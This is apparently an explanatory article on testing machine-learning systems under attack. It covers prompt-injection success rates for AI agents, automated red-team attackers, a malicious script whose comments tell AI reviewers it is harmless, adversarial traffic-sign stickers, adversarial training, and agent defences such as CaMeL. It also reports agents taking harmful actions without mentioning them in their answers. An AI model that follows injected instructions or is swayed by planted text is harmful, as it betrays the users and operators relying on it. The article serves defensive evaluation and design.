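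OpenAI's internal test and the test in Anthropic's card rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks in OpenAI's test succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Sol the easiest of the three to attack. In Anthropic's card, Sol was the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic warns that the percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in use.

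As with the re-tested defences, an attacker that adapts to its target can succeed far more often than a fixed collection of attacks. The collected attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 0.5% of single attempts. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

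Test results also depend on which models the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A collection made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Collections also go out of date. Gray Swan's set from the 2025 contest broke most models in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts, but TechFeed reports that newer Claude models resisted it so well that Anthropic replaced it.

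Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, up to about 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same attackers, at 95% confidence, and other attackers might succeed in more.

Gray Swan has since started publishing its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attempts, ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. This removes the developer's influence over what is published, but it also means that most of the comparable figures for prompt injection depend on one company's attacks.

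### Thousands of attacks and few weaknesses

Developers also use successful attacks to train their models. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more attacks make better training material. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the same practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on PISmith's successful attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, and tried three new attacks on both copies.

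| Attacker used for training | Success rate in practice | Working attacks collected | Worst result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% of test tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% of test tasks hijacked |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports the counts of working attacks and points out that the test had only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. Of these 40 tasks, the two models lost 19 and 11, a difference just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. But the attacker with more successes produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

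He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. An automated attacker earns a reward for each success, so once it finds a method that works, it keeps using it. Both attackers also earned rewards for variety, but these were based on differences in wording. RL-Hammer could earn its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Suppose an agent has ten separate weaknesses. One attacker produces 7,000 attacks that exploit two of them, and another produces 4,000 that exploit five. Even if training on a set of attacks fixes every weakness they exploit, the first set leaves eight weaknesses and the second leaves five.

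*AutoPI* (2026) argues that a success rate is an average over the methods in a test, so it can't reveal a weakness to a method the test leaves out. The paper recommends reporting, alongside the success rate, how many methods the test covers. It cites an experiment in which training on additional attacks, most of them variations on two templates, raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

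Human attackers also repeat themselves. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A developer should count these attacks as one serious weakness that many models share.

To try to get more variety, He and colleagues rewarded their own attacker for successes that earlier methods couldn't explain. After training on the results, Qwen3-4B still completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before training. This matters because an agent that stops work whenever it sees suspicious text is very hard to hijack but of little use. Persistent attackers, with around 250 tries per task, broke at most 10% of the 40 test tasks on any of the three models tested against them.

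### Misleading comments in malicious code

There is much less evidence from systems in use. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) starts from a real case. The company lets customers run small programs on its network and checks them automatically for abuse. In March 2026, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments in several languages, telling any AI reviewer that the code was harmless. Comments don't affect what a program does, so their only purpose was to influence the reviewer.

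The researchers added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven language models to judge the scripts. They grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up.

| Share of the file made up of comments | Scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None added | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a small amount of misleading text can get a script through, while a large amount gives it away.

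This curve can rise because each point shows the detection rate when the attacker adds exactly that amount of text, while a worst-case curve allows any amount up to that limit. One of the seven models detected 90% of the scripts when no comments were added, 67% with 20 comments and 72% with 1,000. An attacker allowed to add up to 1,000 comments can stop at 20, so the model's worst-case detection rate at that limit is at most 67%. It could be lower, because the attacker can choose the most effective number of comments for each script.

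Script size probably explains much of the pattern across all seven models. The same comment makes up a larger share of a small file than of a large one, so the group under 1% must contain many of the large scripts, which were hard to judge even without added comments. Without them, the models detected only 17.6% of the 33 scripts over 3 megabytes, but they caught nearly every script under half a megabyte. Averaged over all 100 scripts, Cloudflare's results by script size give detection rates of about 67% without added comments, 65% with one comment and 67% with 20. A few comments therefore made almost no difference on average when the scripts were the same, although they clearly affected one model.

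Thornton (2026) found something similar when language models did a related task, looking for security flaws in code. Misleading comments didn't meaningfully reduce detection, and more elaborate ones worked no better than simple ones. Removing all comments made the weaker models miss more flaws, because comments also contain useful information. Cloudflare recommends removing comments, but this advice may suit scripts from unknown customers better than code from a company's own programmers.

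### Stickers on real traffic signs

Other tests of commercial products are more reassuring. Researchers have long known how to make stickers that hide a traffic sign from an image recognition model, but most tested them on academic models, and a car contains more than the model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the attacks on four commercial car models from leading brands in the United States. They developed the stickers on publicly available recognition models, since car makers don't publish theirs.

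The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, and 28 of them had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. In the original laboratory conditions, the researchers' copies of the attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published figures, so poor copying can't explain the difference.

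Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory is a major reason. Once the system detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its location until the car has passed. A sticker that hides the sign therefore has to work every time the system looks. If it works with probability $q$ each time, and the system looks $n$ times independently, the chance that the sign stays hidden is

$$q^n.$$

With $q = 90\%$ and $n = 10$, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time, but a laboratory that measured success image by image would report 90%. For some published attacks with rates of about 50% to 90%, the researchers' new measure gives at most 6.6%, even when the attacker knows the whole model.

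The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. One false detection is enough, so the chance of success is $1-(1-q)^n$, as with repeated prompt injections. Even if the attack fools the car on only half of its looks, ten independent looks give a success rate of 99.9%. Successive views of one sign are too similar to be independent, so the real difference between hiding and faking signs is probably smaller than in these calculations.

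The low average also hides a serious failure. One attack worked every time against a function of one commercial system, though its original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistently fooling one commercial car. Owners of an affected car are still at risk even if the same sticker fails on other brands.

### What attackers do in practice

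Many laboratory attacks use a model's gradients. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argue in a position paper that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients to attack a system in the real world.

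*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see inside a network intrusion detector and usually can't query it either. The properties the detector measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are therefore more practical.

Attacks can work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could run much the same search as a gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best, although this takes more attempts. The people who broke the agents in Gray Swan's contests succeeded thousands of times without access to the closed models' gradients. The findings of Apruzzese and colleagues therefore support adding other kinds of attack to the tests, but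 they are a poor reason to stop testing.

Some real attacks are also clumsy. The script that Cloudflare found contained thousands of lines of reassuring comments. In the company's test, adding 1,000 comments made five of the seven models more likely to detect a malicious script. A worst-case test would greatly overestimate this attacker's skill, but other attackers may be more careful.

Reports from practitioners suggest that unusual attacks on AI are still uncommon. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, draws on its work for more than 625,000 organisations and describes evidence of entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". Most of what Sophos saw was familiar crime done faster. Organisations in the survey cited by *Ares* called adversarial examples "futuristic", but that was before many of them had agents that could read email and act on it. A company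 that doesn't expect such attacks is unlikely to look for them.

Incident counts are probably also too low for other reasons. Users often see only an agent's final answer, and the recent contest showed that an agent can take a harmful action without mentioning it in that answer. Victims who do notice an attack may prefer not to tell their customers.

Contests can overstate how often real attacks succeed, because they reward effort that a real attacker might not make. Participants in the recent contest could also see the conversation before their injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Outside the contest, an attacker might know less but have more time, and could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns.

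The prize money is a rough measure of how little effort the attacks took. It came to less than $3 per successful attack in 2025 and less than $5 in the later contest. Some people took part for the challenge, so these figures understate the effort, but a thief who could empty a bank account would have a much stronger incentive than the contestants did.

A year without a known incident is evidence of robustness only if people attacked the system during that year. If an operator's logs show 1,000 similar, independent attempts that all failed, the success rate per attempt is probably below 0.3%. If they show only ten such attempts, the rate could be as high as 26%. The logs also have to be complete, because a successful attack that nobody recognised would be missing from the count.

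## How the distinction changes design, testing and regulation

Developers who treat clean accuracy and behaviour under attack as separate requirements need to attack their own models before anyone else does and decide how much clean accuracy they would give up to make those attacks fail.

### Attacks in the design cycle

Traditionally, a developer collects data, chooses the features and the learning algorithm, trains the classifier and measures its accuracy. The developer responds to attackers only after they find a weakness in the released classifier, by studying the new attacks and then retraining the classifier or adding a feature that detects them. The attackers then look for another weakness. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race. They want the developer to simulate both sides of it before release, without relying on secrets that an attacker might discover.

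This affects training and feature design as well as the final test. If a system retrains on data collected during use, the developer should first look for examples planted by an attacker and remove them. The developer should also choose features that are hard to fake. A spam filter can match words inexactly to catch misspellings, and a fingerprint reader can check for signs of a living finger. An attacker who influences the collected data might steer the developer towards features that are easy to manipulate, so the developer should judge each feature by its resistance to tampering as well as by how well it separates the classes.

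Biggio and colleagues only outline these steps. Their experiments dealt with testing trained models and choosing between them, and they admit their method gives only general guidance on which attacks to simulate.

Developers can most easily apply the distinction when choosing between models. Reznik and colleagues list three defended ImageNet networks with almost the same clean accuracy, measured on the same 1,000 photographs. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

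| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 87.8 million | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46.4 million | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S with a convolutional stem | 50.3 million | 75.0% | 53.6% |

The first and last networks differ by three correctly classified photographs on the ordinary test but by 148 under attack, where the largest network does worst. These figures are for a single attack budget, so the developer would still need to see accuracy across the full range of budgets.

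### Training against an attacker

Comparing models helps only if at least one of them is robust. Adversarial training tries to produce such a model by changing what the training algorithm minimises. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce the average loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the loss under the worst permitted change instead. For $n$ training examples, the objective is

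$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

The maximum is an attack on the current model, and the minimum is training against that attack. The algorithm alternates between them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and change every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
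2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, and move the value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

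For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the random start raises it to 103, and the gradient always points towards a brighter pixel. The attack raises the brightness to 105, then 107, then 109. That is over the limit of 108, so the attack brings it back to 108, where it stays.

Step 5 treats the altered images as ordinary training data, although they depend on the parameters that the algorithm is adjusting. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the worst change. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at different altered images but reached very similar losses, which suggests that no nearby change was much worse than the ones found.

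When the researchers trained the network on changes made in a single large step instead of several small ones, it learned to handle only that narrow set of changes and was not robust to the multi-step attack at all. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every image when trained against the multi-step attack.

As the comparison of norms showed, adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reduced the same defence's accuracy to 0% by changing only the background, by any amount, which left the digit readable to a person. They also drew random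 lines across the digits, without any knowledge of the network, and typically found an error within about six tries.

### The price in computing and clean accuracy

Each step of the inner attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the parameter update takes one more of each. A ten-step attack therefore requires eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch, compared with one of each in ordinary training. The steps can't run in parallel on more processors because each starts from the result of the previous one.

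The measured slowdown is often smaller than the number of passes suggests. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one round through the training data for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack, about 6.4 times as long. At those speeds, 100 rounds would take roughly half an hour with ordinary training and nearly three and a half hours with the attack. Using ordinary training for the first 30 rounds would save about a quarter of the longer time.

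Other methods replace the long attack with something that takes less computation. The method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) takes about as much computation as a three-step attack. *SORA* (2026) describes one that needs a single attack step. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it gave a small network 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, so reducing computation doesn't guarantee much robustness on harder images.

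More computing power doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand attack. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing power improved the results of adversarial training less than those of ordinary training. A sixfold increase in training time matters little for a half-hour run, but it could rule out adversarial training for a model that already takes months to train.

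The loss of clean accuracy varies much more than the averages suggest. Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models tested under ℓ∞ were between 0.1 and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, one defended model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and another was 20.5 points less accurate. Bunzel compares a two-point loss to an insurance premium that a business might accept, while a ten-point loss could make the model unusable. Papers that propose defences rarely report how much less accurate the defended model is than an ordinary one, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the loss was two points or ten.

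A developer can decide in advance how much clean accuracy a model may lose in exchange for robustness. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) sets this limit at five percentage points for models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the closest match in a database. After three rounds, ordinary adversarial training had already lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points on one model and 6.9 on another, so it produced no version of either model that had any robustness and met the limit. The paper's own method stayed within the limit, and the two models found the right place for 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked photographs. Without the limit, ordinary adversarial training eventually did better, at 56.1% and 58.3%, but lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy. The better method therefore depends on how much clean accuracy the developer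 is willing to lose.

### When the more robust model makes fewer errors

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. Model A is right on 95% of clean inputs and 10% of attacked ones, while model B is right on 88% of clean inputs and 55% of attacked ones. The table shows how many errors each would make on 10,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs attacked | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
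|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 925 | 1,365 |
| 13.5% | 1,648 | 1,646 |
| 20% | 2,200 | 1,860 |

B makes 7 more errors than A on every 100 clean inputs and 45 fewer on every 100 attacked ones. If an error under attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error, B is the better choice once the attacked share exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.45\,c}.$$

If all errors cost the same, $q^*$ is 13.5%. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as any other error, $q^*$ falls to 1.5%. A bank might lose far more by accepting a forged document than by sending an honest customer's document for a second check, so it could reasonably choose B even if attacks were rare.

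Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of this kind, in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. But Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye broke that defence later the same year, so the true threshold was higher. Overestimating a defence in this way can change the threshold a lot. If a better attack showed that B's accuracy under attack was 15%, not 55%, its advantage on attacked inputs would shrink from 45 points to 5, and the threshold would rise from 13.5% to 58%.

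The same comparison included a third model that was more accurate than the defended one and more robust than the undefended one, but it was never the best choice. This can happen when a compromise gives up too much accuracy and too much robustness. At the attack rate where A and B each make about 1,650 errors, a model C with 90% clean accuracy and 25% accuracy under attack would make about 1,880. A makes the fewest errors when attacks are rarer than that, and B does when they are more common.

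The attacked share of inputs depends partly on the model, although the calculation so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker 50 cents and each success earns a dollar. Attacking A then brings an average profit of 40 cents, while attacking B loses 5 cents. Attackers who work this out will leave B alone and keep attacking A. If their attempts come to make up 20% of A's inputs, A is wrong 22% of the time, while B, with no attacks, is wrong 12% of the time. A developer who saw no attacks before release and chose A for its clean accuracy would have helped to cause the attacks that made A the worse choice.

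B offers much less protection if an attacker has unlimited attempts. Assuming each attempt has an independent chance of success, the attacker eventually succeeds against both, needing about 1.1 attempts on average against A and 2.2 against B. Limits on retries therefore make robustness more valuable. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that bans users the first time they try to upload a forbidden image. With only one attempt, the attacker would succeed 90% of the time against A and 45% against B.

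### Reasons to put clean accuracy first

Carlini and colleagues accept that any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm. Gilmer and colleagues go further and question whether robustness to small input changes improves security at all in most of the cases researchers use to justify it.

Their main example is the stop sign. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss one could design a subtle pattern that fools its vision system, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray meant to spoil photographs of the number plate. In these cases, a model that resists subtle changes leaves the attacker's easiest route open, while its lower accuracy on unaltered images causes errors every day. The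 researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, but didn't find a convincing one.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs, hoping the model gets one wrong. This attack succeeds 5% of the time against model A and 12% against model B. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed, so they conclude that developers should assume such a defence makes a system less secure.

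Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He pointed out that attackers care less about how many errors exist than about whether they can find an error easily and repeat it. Against an undefended network, an attacker can often calculate such an error in a single step. He thought that in most cases it was too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

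The argument that attackers have easier routes is strong for traffic signs, but it doesn't apply to every system. A spammer's whole task is to get past the filter. For an attacker who wants a company's files from its email agent, hiding a sentence in an email may be the easiest route. These attackers have no reason to keep their changes small, so in such cases the argument supports testing against less restricted attacks, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend.

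### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Developers can also limit the harm that follows from a wrong answer, whatever caused it. Stop signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack the signs they should have, so a self-driving car has to stay safe when its vision system detects no stop sign. A car that can do this is also better protected against someone who hides a sign with a sticker.

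The simplest such design lets the model refuse doubtful inputs and pass them to a person. Because the model will also refuse some ordinary inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask developers to show how clean accuracy changes with the refusal threshold. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, including 1,000 attacks, and refuses 90% of the attacks and 1% of the ordinary inputs. Its reviewers would get 900 attacks and 9,990 ordinary inputs, or about eleven false alarms for every attack, and might soon stop looking carefully. An attacker could also trigger refusals on purpose to overload the reviewers or shut out legitimate users.

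The harm an attack on an AI agent can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward messages to an attacker, even if an injected instruction deceives it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) extends this to a general principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so its designs restrict the tasks an agent can do.

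Such restrictions would matter less if a model could reliably tell instructions from data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this problem to one that operating systems have already dealt with. An operating system can mark an area of memory as holding either data or runnable code, so an attacker who gets malicious code into the data area can't run it. A language model receives instructions and data together as text, with no comparable barrier between them.

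Developers have tried to train models to separate instructions from data. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) gives untrusted material its own message type and trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers that follow an injected one. It was among the twelve language model defences that failed when re-tested with attacks tailored to them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists this separation as an open research problem, starting with how to define it.

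CaMeL, a design from 2025, puts the defense outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. One language model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the report. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools and can't change the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

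If Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to an attacker, the second model can't carry it out. The email could still cause it to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The software would have a record that the address came from an email, and could refuse to send a confidential report there or ask the user first. Someone must have written a suitable rule for this protection to work, but neither model has to detect the attack.

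*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that a CaMeL agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the design stopped nearly all the prompt injections in that test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to groups of agents that exchange information, calls the loss of completed tasks comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

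Task Shield, another defence that has scored well on AgentDojo, checks during use whether each instruction and action serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result in which 2.07% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.79% of tasks. The undefended agents may have differed, so comparing this completion rate with CaMeL's doesn't show which defence reduces task completion more. Task Shield's low attack rate may also not hold up against attacks designed for it. An attacker can't get past CaMeL's rules with persuasive text alone, and has to find a mistake in the rules or in the software that enforces them.

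Designs like CaMeL also allow an exact definition of security, at least for some kinds of harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies agents that plan first and then act under a trusted monitor. It counts an agent as secure if prompt injection lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data that a reference agent wouldn't also reveal. This definition doesn't cover how well the agent does its task.

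An attacker can also do harm without instructions. If a hotel's website falsely claims that every other hotel in town has closed, an agent may book a room there even if it treats the page purely as data. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a clean separation of instructions and data should stop many prompt injections but not all. When a decision depends on claims in untrusted material, the developer still needs an accurate and robust model, or a person who checks the result.

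### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes the distinction explicit by requiring high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifetime. The Act uses these terms differently from machine learning research. In the article, robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for instance by having a backup. The article puts deliberate attacks, including poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, under cybersecurity. A company that tested its model only on noisy or damaged inputs would have covered robustness in the Act's sense without learning anything about the model's accuracy under attack.

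Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies to state the accuracy of a high-risk system, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the company has tested. Neither article sets a pass mark, a perturbation budget or a type of attack. However, the Act explicitly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

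These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to show that they comply, weren't ready. The European standards bodies have been drafting one standard for accuracy and robustness and another for cybersecurity, so the details of testing under attack may end up in a different document from those of testing accuracy.

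In the United States, NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats accuracy and robustness as parts of being "valid and reliable", and puts resistance to attack under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". It recommends that organisations measure accuracy on test data that represent the expected conditions of use, and that they evaluate and document security, but it leaves the choice of attacks to them. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, also from NIST, helps with that choice by describing the known attacks and the limits of the defences against them, but doesn't prescribe a test.

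ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, gives more detail on methods. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical tests, formal proofs and field trials. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove properties of a network, such as that its answer stays stable over a stated range of inputs. A company that follows the second part has to state the property and the range exactly, which the Act and the NIST framework don't require. But the company chooses both, and could choose a range far too narrow to cover the changes a real attacker would make.

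None of these documents requires a security evaluation curve. In their checklist for researchers, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting one up to the budget at which the attack always succeeds, and reporting it with the clean accuracy and a precise threat model. A company could meet the wording of the rules with one accuracy figure and one test at a single attack strength, so a buyer who wants the whole curve has to ask for it in the contract.
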